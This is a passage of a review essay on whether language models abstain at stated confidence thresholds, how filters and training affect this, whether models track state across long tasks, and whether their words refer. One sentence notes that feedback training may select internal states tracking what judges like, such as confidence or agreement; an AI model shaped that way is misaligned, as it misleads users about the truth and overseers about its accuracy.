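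The 93% abstention rate with the line left little room for an increase, but abstention didn't rise without the line either, where it had much more room. In four additional models that abstained on 38% to 66% of questions with the line, the higher threshold added at most 3.4 percentage points.

Other changes in wording affected abstention more than the threshold did. With the threshold at 0.75, two paraphrases of the rule produced abstention rates of 35% and 10%. A line that permitted abstention without giving a threshold produced a rate of 55%, and a request for a short reply produced 9%.

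The nearly constant abstention rate with the line could be rational if the models gave almost every answer less than a 50% chance of being right. The final version of OLMo 3 declined 483 of 500 questions and got 32% of those right when forced to answer, so for that model such low confidence would not be far off. Across the 12 checkpoints, though, the models abstained far too much at the 0.5 threshold. A filter using corrected P(True) values let through answers to 46% of the same questions, and 71% of those answers were right.

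#### When the probability is supplied

To check whether the models failed only because they lacked good estimates, Moon gave them the estimates. For each of 50 questions, Moon showed the model its own answer, stated the probability that it was correct, repeated the scoring rule and asked whether to give the answer or abstain. If the stated probability is 80%, the model should give the answer at a threshold of 0.5 and abstain at 0.9.

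The models averaged 0.037 on a scale where 1 means following the rule exactly and 0 means ignoring the threshold. The average rose to 0.182 when the prompt contained only the numbers and no actual question. Some of the models weighed their own assessment of the answer alongside the supplied number, which may explain part of the failure. Two larger models in a smaller follow-up, Qwen3-14B and Phi-4, scored higher, at 0.46 and 0.31. They could partly apply the rule to a supplied number but did not apply it to their own answers, since raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 changed their abstention on ordinary questions by only 3.4 and 2.6 points.

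#### How frontier models compare

Larger commercial models respond to the threshold but are still overconfident. According to Moon, the four that Kalai and colleagues tested on SimpleQA abstained more as the threshold rose, but scored worse than always abstaining at 0.75 and 0.9. At 0.5, all four scored better than always abstaining. Under this scoring rule, a model scores worse than always abstaining exactly when its accuracy on the questions it answers is below the threshold. At 0.75, each model was therefore right on fewer than three quarters of the questions it answered.

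On a similar set of questions, the final versions of the four small models also scored lower at the 0.75 and 0.9 thresholds than they would have by always abstaining. Unlike the frontier models, none of them abstained detectably more at the higher threshold. Neither study controlled for size or training, so either or both may explain the difference. Still, it suggests that the frontier models mainly needed better estimates of whether their answers were right, or a greater margin of caution, while the small models had yet to learn to use any such estimate to follow the rule.

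### Training a model or filtering its answers

Developers can train a model to decide whether to answer, train it to report its confidence more accurately, or leave it unchanged and filter its answers from outside. Whichever method they choose must work on questions and thresholds not used in training.

#### Training the decision

Moon trained OLMo 3 7B on 2,276 TriviaQA questions to answer only when its corrected P(True) exceeded a stated threshold of 0.5 or 0.9. Afterwards the model answered 31% of questions at 0.5 and none at 0.9, but only 17% at the more lenient threshold of 0.3, which it had not seen in training. Adding the instruction "Keep your reply to a few words" raised the share it answered at 0.75 from 1% to at least 93%.

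Training on four thresholds helped. The model then answered 64% of questions at a threshold of 0.3, 27% at 0.5 and 5% at 0.75. At 0.4 and 0.6, which it had not seen in training, it scored higher than it would have by always abstaining. But asking for a short reply still undid the abstention. The original two-threshold training worked better on Qwen2.5-7B, which scored higher than always abstaining would have at the unseen threshold of 0.75, although this was a single training run.

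Terven and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B with four versions of reinforcement learning. The results varied so much from run to run that none of the planned comparisons showed a reliable improvement. On NQ-Open, which the training did not include, all four versions scored lower than always abstaining would have.

The researchers identify one difficulty in the reward. At a threshold of 0.65, a right answer earned 0.35 and a wrong one −0.65. At 0.85, they earned 0.15 and −0.85. The gap between right and wrong answers is 1 in both cases, and training scored each reply by its reward relative to the average for other replies to the same question. If all the sampled replies were answers, the threshold cancelled out and the model learned nothing about it. Only a mixture of answers and abstentions could teach the model when to abstain. It is unknown whether this caused the poor results.

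#### Training the percentage

Moon also trained OLMo 3 to report its corrected P(True) as a percentage. In two of three runs, it learned to report 29% for about 99% of its answers. This was less overconfident than its original percentages, which were nearly all close to the maximum, but the new ones varied too little to help anyone choose between answers. Qwen2.5-7B again did better, learning to use 14 different percentages, and a filter based on them beat always abstaining at 0.75.

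Shifting hidden states so that the reported percentage matches the accuracy signal may transfer more easily. According to *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, the effect of this shift on stated confidence carried over to other datasets, and from base models to their post-trained versions. The method requires access to the model's internals, which users of most commercial services lack.

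#### Filtering from outside

With an outside filter, the model always produces an answer, and ordinary software shows it only if the corrected P(True) meets the threshold. A stricter threshold can therefore never let more answers through, however the model interprets its instructions. In Moon's main experiment, the filter released answers to 46% of questions at a threshold of 0.5, and 71% of those answers were right. At 0.75 it answered 17% of questions, with 82% of the answers right, and at 0.9 it answered 4%, with 89% right. The filter clearly beat the "I abstain" line at 0.5 but not at 0.75.

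Terven and colleagues improved the filter by training a second copy of the model to recognise right answers. They generated four answers to each of 2,000 questions, marked them automatically and trained the copy on the 8,000 results. On new TriviaQA questions, the trained copy released answers to an average of 30.9% of questions across two thresholds, compared with 20.2% for the simple filter. Of the answers it released, 14.5% were wrong, compared with 23.0% of those the simple filter released.

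Both filters did worse on other kinds of question. On NQ-Open, 43.0% of the selector's answers were wrong, and it scored lower than it would have by always abstaining. Faulty marking may explain part of this, because answers had to match a reference answer exactly. When the researchers reviewed 75 NQ-Open responses, they found 19 right answers that the automatic marking had rejected. Correcting these brought the selector's score close to the score for always abstaining, but not clearly above it.

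Moon found that how well a filter transfers between datasets depends on the direction. A filter corrected on TriviaQA let through too many wrong PopQA answers at 0.75 and scored below always abstaining. One corrected on PopQA was cautious on TriviaQA and beat the "I abstain" line at 0.5. This is likely because PopQA contains more obscure subjects, so an answer with the same P(True) is less likely to be right there.

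The filter that Nguyen and colleagues built from the commit-abstain circuit transferred better. It is a small network that reads the activity of each component in the circuit separately, whereas the model's own decision depends only on their combined effect. The filter chose correctly between answering and abstaining 81.4% of the time, 12.2 percentage points more than the models' own scores did, and cut false abstentions from 32.0% to 12.7%. On two question sets it was not trained on, it still improved the decisions of all 12 models tested, by an average of 6.9 points. But recognising that a question has no answer may be an easier skill to transfer than recognising a wrong answer to an ordinary question.

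A filter needs relatively few marked answers. For OLMo 3 at a threshold of 0.75, the filter did worse than always abstaining after P(True) was corrected with 100 marked answers, but better with 200. However, the marked questions must resemble the ones people will ask. A hospital could collect 200 typical questions about its own records. The developer of a general chatbot has no such sample, because users may move from well-known trivia to obscure biography in the same conversation.

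## Whether a model keeps track of what it has said and of a changing world

A filter like Moon's checks one answer at a time, but whether an answer is right often depends on something earlier, such as a running total, the position of the pieces in a chess game, or a promise in one of the model's previous replies. Such answers require world-tracking, which means keeping a consistent picture of a situation and updating it as the situation changes. Lloyd thinks GPT-4 could not do this at all, and that this inability explains why it contradicts itself and why nobody should rely on what it says.

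### Lloyd's argument from time

The argument in *What is it like to be a bot?* runs roughly as follows:

1. The behaviour of an animal or a machine reveals which things in the world it responds to.
2. GPT-4 contradicts itself without noticing.
3. People notice contradictions because their awareness of each moment retains the moment just past and anticipates the next.
4. GPT-4 has nothing that does the same job.
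5. It therefore cannot keep a consistent, up-to-date model of its surroundings.
6. So none of its statements are epistemically secure.

Inferring a world from behaviour builds on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's method for studying minds from the outside. A bat chases a decoy as eagerly as a real moth, so its world contains something like "prey" but no difference between real and fake moths. A moth's colour has no effect on the bat, so the bat's world has no colour. A thermostat responds only to the temperature where it hangs. If someone holds a match under it, it will turn off the heating while the room freezes, so Lloyd sees no reason to credit it with a world. The method suited GPT-4 because people knew little about how the network worked inside.

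The account of human awareness comes from Edmund Husserl, a philosopher of the early twentieth century. Someone listening to a melody hears each note as following the last, without having to recall the earlier note. Husserl calls this retention. The listener also expects the tune to go on in a certain way, which Husserl calls protention, and notices at once if the pianist hits a wrong key. Lloyd stresses that neither is memory in the usual sense. Remembering yesterday's concert, which Husserl calls recollection, is deliberate and temporary, while retention and protention accompany every waking moment.

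Lloyd thinks GPT-4 keeps track of neither what it has said nor a changing world. During training, an algorithm compares each predicted token with the one that actually came next. In use, the model outputs the predicted token without any such comparison. He concludes that GPT-4 is a "gigantic reflex engine" whose moves are forgotten as soon as they are made. He offers this as a hypothesis, and he regards the fault as a contingent feature of this kind of model, while some other critics have claimed that it is a limit of computation itself.

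### What a few conversations can establish

Inferring a world from behaviour is reasonable if the tests are varied enough. Researchers can tell what a bat responds to by changing a decoy's shape, colour and movement one at a time. Lloyd relied on a few conversations with one system and on other people's published examples, which show that GPT-4 sometimes contradicted itself but not how often. Failing at a task also doesn't necessarily mean lacking the ability, since a person who can count may still lose count while someone else shouts out random numbers.

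The claim about people also has a problem, because retention covers only the moment just past, while GPT-4's contradictions stretched over several replies. A person would catch most of those contradictions by remembering or rereading the earlier replies, which is recollection by Lloyd's own distinction. So a lack of retention is an odd explanation for the contradictions.

Whether GPT-4 has an analogue of retention depends partly on its architecture, the transformer, which nearly all current language models use. Each time a transformer produces a token, its input is the whole conversation so far, including its own replies, up to a maximum length. Lloyd grants that GPT-4's maximum of 128,000 tokens was far more than his conversations needed. Because the earlier text is an input at every step and doesn't have to be retrieved, it is more like retention than recollection, at least in function.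 When a prediction turns out wrong, later tokens can depend on the text that showed it was wrong, although Lloyd is right that no algorithm corrects the weights during the conversation.

In the sorting dialogue, GPT-4 copied a stray "in" from one reply into the next, so it had access to its earlier text. The fault seems to lie in how it used that text, and experiments on newer models support this.

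### Errors that compound, and errors that invite more errors

The simplest explanation for failures on long tasks is that errors compound, whether or not the model is aware of what it is doing. If a model gets each step right with probability p, and a single mistake ruins the task, its chance of completing t steps is pᵗ. At 99% per step, that is 37% after 100 steps. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, used similar reasoning in a 2023 talk to argue that models which generate text one token at a time are doomed.

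Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turned the formula around to find the number of steps H at which the chance of success falls to one half:

H = ln(0.5) / ln(p)

| Accuracy per step | Steps at which success falls to 50% |
|---|---|
| 90% | 7 |
| 99% | 69 |
| 99.9% | 693 |
| 99.99% | about 6,930 |

Raising a model's accuracy per step from 99% to 99.9% makes the tasks it can manage ten times as long, though a test of single steps would show a gain of only 0.9 percentage points. Long tasks could therefore quickly become possible, by the same arithmetic that made them look hopeless. That arithmetic assumes that accuracy stays constant and that the model never corrects a mistake, and neither has to be true.

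The researchers tested real models on a task that requires no planning or outside knowledge. The prompt contains a dictionary that assigns whole numbers between −99 and 99 to common five-letter words. Each turn names a word, and the model must look up its number and add it to a running total. If "apple" is 17 and "chair" is −40, the correct totals are 17 and then −23. Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters did this without writing out any reasoning. All but the two smallest were almost always right on the first turn, but even the best, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of getting through 15 turns without a mistake.

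Accuracy on individual turns also fell as the task went on. The growing length of the text or the model's own mistakes might have caused this. To separate these causes, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with invented ones, controlled what share of these were wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. A turn counted as right if the model added the correct number to the previous total, even if that total was wrong.

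With an error-free history, very large models such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 were nearly perfect at turn 100, so length was not the problem for them. But the models made more new errors as the researchers put more errors into the history. The paper calls this self-conditioning, and larger models were just as prone to it. This is probably because pretraining teaches a network to continue a text in keeping with what came before, and a page of wrong sums is most likely to continue with another wrong sum.

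This is nearly the opposite of Lloyd's diagnosis. If a model forgot its moves as soon as it made them, altering its past answers would have no effect. The study didn't include GPT-4, but the models it tested are also transformers, and their past mistakes influenced them too much.

#### Defending an early mistake

A model can also commit to an answer too soon and then produce support for it. In *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball* (2023), Zhang and colleagues asked ChatGPT and GPT-4 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a certain number is prime. The models usually answered "yes" or "no" before showing any working. When that answer was wrong, the explanation after it often contained a new falsehood, such as a pair of factors whose product isn't the number.

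When the researchers presented these false explanations separately, ChatGPT identified 67% of its mistakes and GPT-4 identified 87%. This suggests that GPT-4 could often recognise its errors as errors, which Lloyd doubted, when the false claim no longer supported an answer it had already given.

#### Facts learned in one direction

Other reasoning errors come from how a model stores facts. Lloyd cites a paper by Berglund and colleagues on the "reversal curse", in which a model trained on "A is B" fails to learn "B is A". The researchers trained models on invented facts, for example that a certain person composed a certain piece of music. The models could then name the piece when given the composer, but did no better than chance at naming the composer when given the piece. GPT-4 had a similar weakness with real people. It named a celebrity's parent correctly 79% of the time, but when given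 the parent, it named the celebrity only 33% of the time.

Models can usually work out "B is A" if the prompt itself contains "A is B". The failure to reverse facts affects those stored in the weights much more than those in the conversation, so it is poor evidence that a model cannot follow a conversation.

### What written reasoning changed

Models such as OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1 write out intermediate steps, often at great length, before they answer. This helps, for example, with questions that require one fact to find another. Communications of the ACM describes work by Mor Geva's group at Tel Aviv University with prompts such as "find the mother of the singer of the hit song Superstition". To answer directly, a model has to identify Stevie Wonder and then his mother in one pass through its layers. Geva's group found that models readily identified the singer, but that the second step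 failed when his identity did not move through the layers quickly enough. Larger models didn't solve the problem, because they tended to use the first half of their layers to find the first fact, however many layers they had. If the model writes "Stevie Wonder" down, the name becomes part of the input, and the model can start looking for his mother from the first layer.

Models did much better on the running-total task when they reasoned in writing. Sinha and colleagues also gave models many words in one turn and looked for the longest list they could add up correctly at least 80% of the time. Without written reasoning, even DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 could not handle more than six words. With it, Gemini 2.5 Pro handled 120, Grok 4 handled 384, Claude 4 Sonnet handled 432 and GPT-5 handled 2,176. The researchers note that a model could in theory add up such a list in parallel, so the task doesn't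 prove that GPT-5 can carry out 2,176 steps that each depend on the last.

Written reasoning also removed self-conditioning. Qwen3 models trained to reason this way were as accurate at turn 100 when every earlier answer was wrong as when every one was right. Asking other models to check their own work did not completely solve the problem. The Qwen3 models' reasoning didn't refer back to earlier answers, which may be why the errors did no harm. Deleting the earlier turns helped models without written reasoning in much the same way.

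So these models became better at following the sum but not at noticing their own contradictions. Following the sum is enough for arithmetic, but in a conversation the user may also need to be told that the model's previous answer was wrong. A model that only works out a new answer may leave the old one uncorrected. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Laban and colleagues in which models that went wrong during a conversation did not recover.

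The same paper tested a simpler kind of tracking, in which a model adds one to a counter at each step, writes down the new value and reads it back. Unlike the running total, the counter stayed accurate over long tasks. But when the researchers inserted extra blocks of text, accuracy fell far more on the counter than on the item the model was working on. In another 2026 experiment, by Pai and Xian, models had to carry a state through 196 tool calls that each depended on the one before. The models lost track of which round they were in, a number they had never written down. Models apparently track a value much better when they write it down.

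### A board, a robot and a city

These experiments measure whether a model's outputs track a changing situation. Researchers have also looked inside networks for a representation of the situation itself. The best-known case is Othello-GPT, a small transformer that Kenneth Li and colleagues described in *Emergent World Representations* (2023).

In Othello, two players place discs on a board of 64 squares and flip any opposing discs they trap between their own. The researchers trained the network only on lists of moves, such as "E3, D3, C4", without giving it the rules or a picture of the board. It learned to continue a game with legal moves almost every time. Using probes trained on its hidden states, the researchers could identify with high accuracy whether each square was empty or held a black or white disc.

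A probe can find information that the network itself never uses. To rule this out, the team altered the hidden states mid-game until the probe read one disc as the opposite colour, then let the network continue. Its predicted moves changed to fit the altered board, even when no legal game could have led to that position. The network's internal board therefore helped determine its predictions.

Communications of the ACM reports that Charles Jin of MIT trained a language model on programs that steer a simulated robot, along with their inputs and outputs. Early in training the model produced random instructions. It then learned the grammar of the programming language, and about three quarters of the way through training it began to write correct programs for more than 90% of prompts. A probe could read the robot's position and direction from the model's hidden states. When Jin changed the meaning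 of the instructions, as if "left" now meant "right", a probe could not learn the new meanings equally well. This suggests that the model had been tracking the robot, and that the probe was not working out the robot's position and direction by itself.

#### Good directions from a bad map

MIT's *Despite its impressive output, generative AI doesn't have a coherent understanding* (2024) describes a study in which Keyon Vafa of Harvard and colleagues found much less order. They argued that correct outputs are weak evidence of a correct internal picture. For example, they found that a transformer could predict valid Connect 4 moves nearly every time without having learned any of the rules. Valid moves are easy to predict in Connect 4 because a player may drop a disc into any column that isn't full.

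Two stricter tests check whether a model has a coherent picture of the Othello board. The first is whether it allows the same continuations after different series of moves that lead to the same board. The second is whether it distinguishes series that lead to different boards. Only one of the transformers trained for the study passed on Othello. Those trained on random play did better than those trained on strategic play, perhaps because random players also make the bad moves that champions avoid, so the training data covers more of what the rules allow.

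Vafa's team trained transformers on routes through New York City, and the models gave turn-by-turn directions with almost perfect accuracy. But none of the models had learned an accurate map of the city. When the researchers reconstructed the map implied by the directions, it contained hundreds of streets that don't exist, some of them running over other streets or joining distant intersections. When they closed 1% of the streets, accuracy fell from nearly 100% to 67%.

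This finding both supports Lloyd's conclusion and complicates his method. Anyone who judged these models by their ordinary directions would have concluded that they had a good map of Manhattan, and only the detours showed that the map was bad. But Lloyd also ran a useful test, somewhat like the detours, when he pressed GPT-4 on its answers. The results also come from small networks trained on a single kind of data. A chatbot that can look at a street map and write out its route might cope with a closed road when these models could not.

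The philosopher Ben Levinstein told Communications of the ACM that language models have partial models of how some parts of the world work, alongside shallower rules of thumb. This view fits all three cases. If it is right, a language model would be reliable where its partial model is accurate, and could fail suddenly where it falls back on a rule of thumb.

### Marcus's case that world models are missing

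The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus is much more critical of language models in *Generative AI’s crippling and widespread failure to induce robust models*. He defines a world model as a persistent, stable and updatable internal representation of some set of things. An ant has one because it tracks its position as it wanders and can then walk straight home, and so does a conventional chess program, which stores the board and updates it after every move. Nobody can point to the place in a language model where it stores its facts about a particular person, and Marcus thinks the lack of such a store causes most of its peculiar errors.

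Much of Marcus's evidence comes from games. ChatGPT correctly explained that a queen cannot jump over a knight, then made that move in a game. OpenAI's reasoning model o3 tried to capture with a pinned pawn, which may not move because it shields its king. Marcus also beat Grok 3 at tic-tac-toe in four moves, using the letters y and z instead of X and O, and the model kept playing after he had won. In an Anthropic experiment, Claude ran a small shop and announced that it would stop offering discount codes, but offered them again within days.

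Marcus is right that these models could not be trusted to track a game, even one whose rules they could recite. The discount codes are an especially good example, because the model had to keep track of its own decision and of a world that other people were changing. His stronger claim, that language models never acquire a proper model of anything, doesn't follow. A network without a readable database may still have a representation in a less readable form, as Othello-GPT does. Marcus calls Othello the only solid result he has seen. Jin's robot looks like another, although both results concern tiny worlds with fixed rules, and no one has found anything comparable for a whole conversation or a shop.

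He also blames missing world models for hallucination in general. The statistical account doesn't easily explain one of his examples, in which ChatGPT called the American comedian Harry Shearer British. Thousands of web pages show where Shearer comes from, so the error can't be due to a fact that appeared only once in training. But a consistent world model wouldn't by itself stop a model from inventing a birthday for Adam Kalai, because its picture of him could be perfectly consistent and contain no birthday. The model would then need to abstain.

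Marcus's examples involve models that were current when he wrote but are now well behind the latest ones. The best evidence on whether tracking has improved comes from much longer tasks.

### Tasks that take a person 27 hours

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures them by the length of the tasks they can complete. According to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR estimates how long each task takes a human expert, then fits a curve to each model's results that predicts the model's chance of success from that time. A model's time horizon is the task length, in human expert time, at which its predicted chance of success is 50%.

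In March 2025 the longest horizon was about an hour. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in November, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that public models now reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. Horizons measure how long a skilled person would take, and the model may take much more or much less time. The model still fails about half of the tasks of that length.

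Even so, a system that kept no track of its earlier actions could not do this. Suppose, for illustration, that such a task takes 1,000 steps, each depending on the ones before. To finish half the time without correcting any mistakes, a model would need to be 99.93% accurate on each step. If it finishes that often with lower accuracy, it must be correcting some of its mistakes. Either way, it has to act on what it did earlier, which Lloyd thought GPT-4 could not do.

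On software tasks, tools help the model with this tracking. Files keep their contents, and a failed test exposes a mistake that the model might otherwise have built on. METR's result is therefore about a model together with its tools, and it is compatible with Marcus's view that the network alone is an unreliable place to store the state of the world. It is still a problem for Lloyd's view, because the model has to read the file, notice that it conflicts with the plan and revise the plan.

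The figure of 27 hours is imprecise. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty about how long people take to do the tasks. This changed the doubling rate of the horizons by less than 10%, but a systematic error as large as the differences between individual people would change the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. If the same factor applied to the new tasks, the true figure could be anywhere from about 12 to 62 hours.

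The time a task takes a person also doesn't translate evenly into difficulty for a model. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, examined 228 tasks and 26 models and found that tasks taking a person 30 minutes were hardly more difficult for models than those taking 2 minutes. Beyond 30 minutes, difficulty rose steadily. Progress from 3-minute tasks to 30-minute tasks was therefore much easier than progress from 30 minutes to 5 hours, so the recent gains, which are all on long tasks, are probably more impressive than the earlier ones.

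Models do worse when nobody can check the result automatically. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report by MIT Technology Review, METR also asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of them useful. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. These failures may have more to do with poor judgement than with losing track, since a model can remember everything about a project and still propose a dull experiment. But they are a reason not to assume that a model that keeps track well in software will also do so in work without automatic tests.

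### From losing track to being insecure

Even if Lloyd was right that GPT-4 could not keep an updated model of its surroundings, some of its statements could still be secure, because many statements don't depend on surroundings that change. Einstein's birthday, 14 March, is the same whatever happened earlier in the conversation. A model could lose its place in a seven-word sentence and still have got that date from a process that would probably have corrected a wrong one. Lloyd's conclusion that none of GPT-4's statements were secure requires the further premise that a system which can't monitor its own output has no other protection against error.

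Reynolds (2026), in *Grounding Without Corrective Control*, gives a reason to doubt that premise. People had been checking and correcting the texts that a model learns from long before training began, and some of the effects of those corrections can survive in the model. If one page misprints Einstein's birthday, thousands of others give the right date. But new facts cannot reach the output of a trained model that works from its weights alone. If a minister resigned this morning, the model will go on naming her as minister, and staying consistent with its earlier replies will not correct the error. Lloyd's conclusion is therefore much more plausible for statements about a changing world than for those about settled facts.

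People have good reason to trust a thermometer that a technician calibrates regularly, even though it can't recognise a faulty reading. This counts against a reply Lloyd could make, that a statement is secure only if the speaker itself can recognise an error. Reynolds accordingly assesses the model together with any records, tools and reviewers that can affect its output. A model that writes a function, runs it, reads the error message and revises the code can correct a mistake that appeared nowhere in its training text, whether or not it has anything like Husserl's retention.

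## Whether words learned from text connect to the world, and why that does not settle truth

A model that runs its own code and reads the error message is directly connected to the program it is writing. When a model answers from its weights, however, it relies only on the text it was trained on, and some philosophers and linguists have concluded that its sentences aren't about anything. If they are right, "Kalai's birthday is March 7" is neither true nor false when a model outputs it, because "Kalai" refers to nobody in that sentence.

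### A dictionary and an octopus

In *The Symbol Grounding Problem*, Harnad (1990) asked how the symbols in a computer program could have meaning of their own, and not just meaning to the people who read them. He compared the program's position to learning Chinese from a dictionary that explains Chinese words only in Chinese. An adult might just manage it by relying on a first language and knowledge of the world, as codebreakers sometimes do with ancient languages. Someone with no first language would go from one meaningless string to the next forever.

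Harnad's solution was to tie basic words to the senses. To learn "horse", a system would first need copies of the shapes that horses cast on the retina, so that it could compare those shapes. It would then need a filter for the features that distinguish horses from mules and donkeys. Once it could pick out horses, it could learn from words alone that a foal is a young horse.

He had in mind programs that manipulate symbols by explicit rules. A language model instead works on lists of numbers, which aren't arbitrary, because words used in similar contexts get similar lists. But *The Vector Grounding Problem* (Coelho Mollo and Millière, 2023) points out that the lists seem to record only how words relate to other words, so the same difficulty arises.

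The best-known version for language models is Emily Bender and Alexander Koller's 2020 thought experiment. Two English-speaking castaways on neighbouring islands message each other through an underwater cable. A very clever octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and can't see either island, but it learns which signals tend to follow which. Then it cuts the cable and answers in place of one of the castaways. Bender and Koller argued that the octopus's replies would mean nothing, because it has no contact with the things the castaways talk about.

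They also expected the octopus to fail when asked about objects it had never perceived, for instance how to build a coconut catapult. Coelho Mollo and Millière reply that language models often answer such questions plausibly, and they retell the story so that the castaways may never notice the switch. In that version, even perfect replies would not show that the octopus meant anything, so the argument has to stand on its premises:

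1. A language model receives only text.
2. Text is only form, meaning marks in a certain order.
3. Form alone doesn't determine what a word refers to.
4. So a model's words refer to nothing, and its sentences have no meaning of their own.

The third step is hard to deny, since the same marks could stand for anything. The second is the weakest, because people wrote the training text, and they were usually writing about something.

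### Reference through a word's history

Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, argue against the second premise with another story. Ants crawling through sand happen to trace the words "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete". Luke, who is taking a logic class, sends a friend the same sentence. The ants haven't said anything, but Luke has said something false about the mathematician Giuseppe Peano, because it was Kurt Gödel who proved this.

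Luke first heard of Peano in a one-sentence article, and the article was wrong. The only substantial thing he believes about Peano is true of Gödel instead. "Peano" in his message still refers to Peano, because Luke got the name from people who got it from other people, in a chain that leads back to the man himself. The philosophers Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam developed this view of reference, called externalism. If Luke's beliefs determined reference, the name would refer to Gödel and his message would be true. Putnam noted that many people can't tell an elm from a beech, yet anyone who points at an elm and calls it a beech has said something false. When such people say "beech", the word refers to beeches because they leave it to experts to say which trees those are.

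Training text has the same kind of history. A model trained on the article that Luke read gets "Peano" from the same chain, whether or not it has access to that chain. The text therefore has a history as well as a form, so the second premise is false.

Mandelkern and Linzen argue that whether a model's words refer depends on whether the model belongs to a community of speakers, as Luke does and the ants don't. They don't claim to have proved that models' words do refer. They end with Izzy, who has lived since birth in a sensory deprivation chamber and communicates only through a text screen. If Izzy wrote Luke's sentence, most people would accept that he had said something about Peano.

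### Whether a camera would help

Harnad's remedy suggests that a model needs sensory input, such as from a camera. Coelho Mollo and Millière disagree, and they attribute part of the confusion to researchers using the word "grounding" for five different relations.

| Kind of grounding | What it connects the word "dog" to |
|---|---|
| Referential | Dogs |
| Sensorimotor | Stored sights and sounds of dogs |
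| Relational | Other words, such as "pet" and "furry" |
| Communicative | What the other person in a conversation means by "dog" |
| Epistemic | Facts about dogs in a database |

Only referential grounding answers Harnad's question. Sensorimotor grounding connects one internal state to another, which doesn't explain what makes a stored picture a picture of dogs. Giving a model a camera is therefore not enough to make its words refer to things, and if a word's history can make it refer, the camera isn't necessary either.

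But history alone may not be enough to make a model's internal states represent things. Millière and Buckner give the example of a frog whose nerve cells respond to flies and occasionally to bees. If the response stood for whatever caused it, it would stand for "fly or bee", and the frog could never be mistaken. A representation must be able to be wrong, so philosophers add that it must have a function that evolution or learning gave it. The frog's response is supposed to detect flies, so responding to a bee is an error.

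Predicting the next token doesn't obviously give a model's internal states the function of tracking the world. Coelho Mollo and Millière think training on human feedback can give them that function. This is plausible if the people judging the replies know the facts, but if they reward confidence or agreement, training may select states that track what the judges like.

Coelho Mollo and Millière leave open whether a model with referential grounding understands anything. Havlík (2023), in *Meaning and understanding in large language models*, asks what we gain from such grounding if it isn't evidence of understanding. At the least, grounding allows a model's statement to refer to dogs, and therefore to be false about them.

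In *Does Thought Require Sensory Grounding?*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2024) doubts that thinking requires senses. He considers "pure thinkers", beings that think but have never sensed anything. Their thoughts would get their content from the inferences that connect them, and could still be true or false. This is easier to imagine for arithmetic than for the thought that lead is grey. Chalmers acknowledges that some strong externalists would deny that such beings can think.

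### Borrowed content

Floridi, Jia and Tohmé (2025), in *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models*, argue that models circumvent the grounding problem without solving it. They compare two routes from a question to a set of conclusions. On the human route, a person can consult and interpret written sources, and can also look at the world. On the model's route, a person writes a prompt, the model produces tokens, and a person interprets the result. The model relies on content that people have already connected to the world.

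Their definition of hallucination follows from this comparison. If h is the questioner's situation, the model hallucinates when

P_AI(h) ⊄ P_human(h)

that is, when its output includes a conclusion that a well-informed person couldn't draw from reliable sources. This concerns support more than truth. Suppose a model had learned only from books printed before 1956, when biologists corrected the number of human chromosomes from 48 to 46. Its answer of 48 would be false but not a hallucination in this sense. An invented birthday that happened to be right would be a hallucination, although true.

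The disagreement with Mandelkern and Linzen is smaller than it looks. Both papers trace a model's content back to people, and they differ over whether borrowing that content is enough to connect the model's words to the world. But Luke also borrowed the name "Peano" from a text, as did almost everyone alive who uses it. The more important difference between Luke and a model is that Luke can check what he read.

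### The argument from intention

Belonging to a community of speakers may require more than having read its texts. Hattangadi and Schoubye (2025) argue in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* that words have meaning only if the speaker has the right kind of intentions, and that language models can't have such intentions.

Hattangadi and Schoubye imagine a woman called Sita who sees something stuck in a window, takes it for the flying mammal, and says "A bat is stuck in the window." Everyone else can see that it is a piece of sporting equipment. Her listeners take her to mean the sporting kind, which would make her statement true. Yet Hattangadi and Schoubye expect most people to judge that what she said was false. If so, her intention helped to determine what "bat" meant, even though her listeners reasonably understood it differently.

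They extend the point to all words, because any string of letters could belong to countless possible languages, and something has to connect the speaker to one of them. The intention can be unconscious. It is enough that Sita's concept of the animal led her to use the word. Kripke also required an intention when one person borrows a name from another, since someone who hears "Napoleon" and gives the name to a pet aardvark is no longer using it to talk about the emperor. Mandelkern and Linzen accept that a minimal intention of this kind may be necessary, but warn against asking more of models than of children, who refer successfully without any clear idea of a speech community.

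Hattangadi and Schoubye think models lack even this minimum, partly because, they say, a model encodes "bat" the same way whether the text is about caves or cricket. This is wrong about current models, whose layers revise the numbers representing each token to fit the surrounding words, so a model can be in different internal states for the two meanings. That doesn't show that the model intends anything, but it removes one reason to think it couldn't.

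They also imagine a community whose language has the same sentences as English but with wildly different meanings. A model trained on that community's texts would plausibly end up with the same weights and outputs as one trained on English, so its outputs don't seem to depend on meaning. But an externalist can accept this. Putnam imagined a Twin Earth where the lakes contain a different liquid that people there call "water". Their word refers to that liquid, even though none of their beliefs distinguish it from ours. By the same reasoning, two identical models could refer to different things because their training texts had different histories.

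Other philosophers try to do without the intention. In Millière and Buckner's survey, Koch argues that a model's design can take its place, because the design ensures that the model continues the established use of a name. Pepp argues that mechanical repetition is enough. New names are harder to explain. A model can draw a picture out of typed characters and name its parts, and those names have no chain of earlier use behind them. Lederman and Mahowald respond that we may credit a model with intentions if doing so gives the most workable explanation of its behaviour.

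### Why meaning leaves accuracy open

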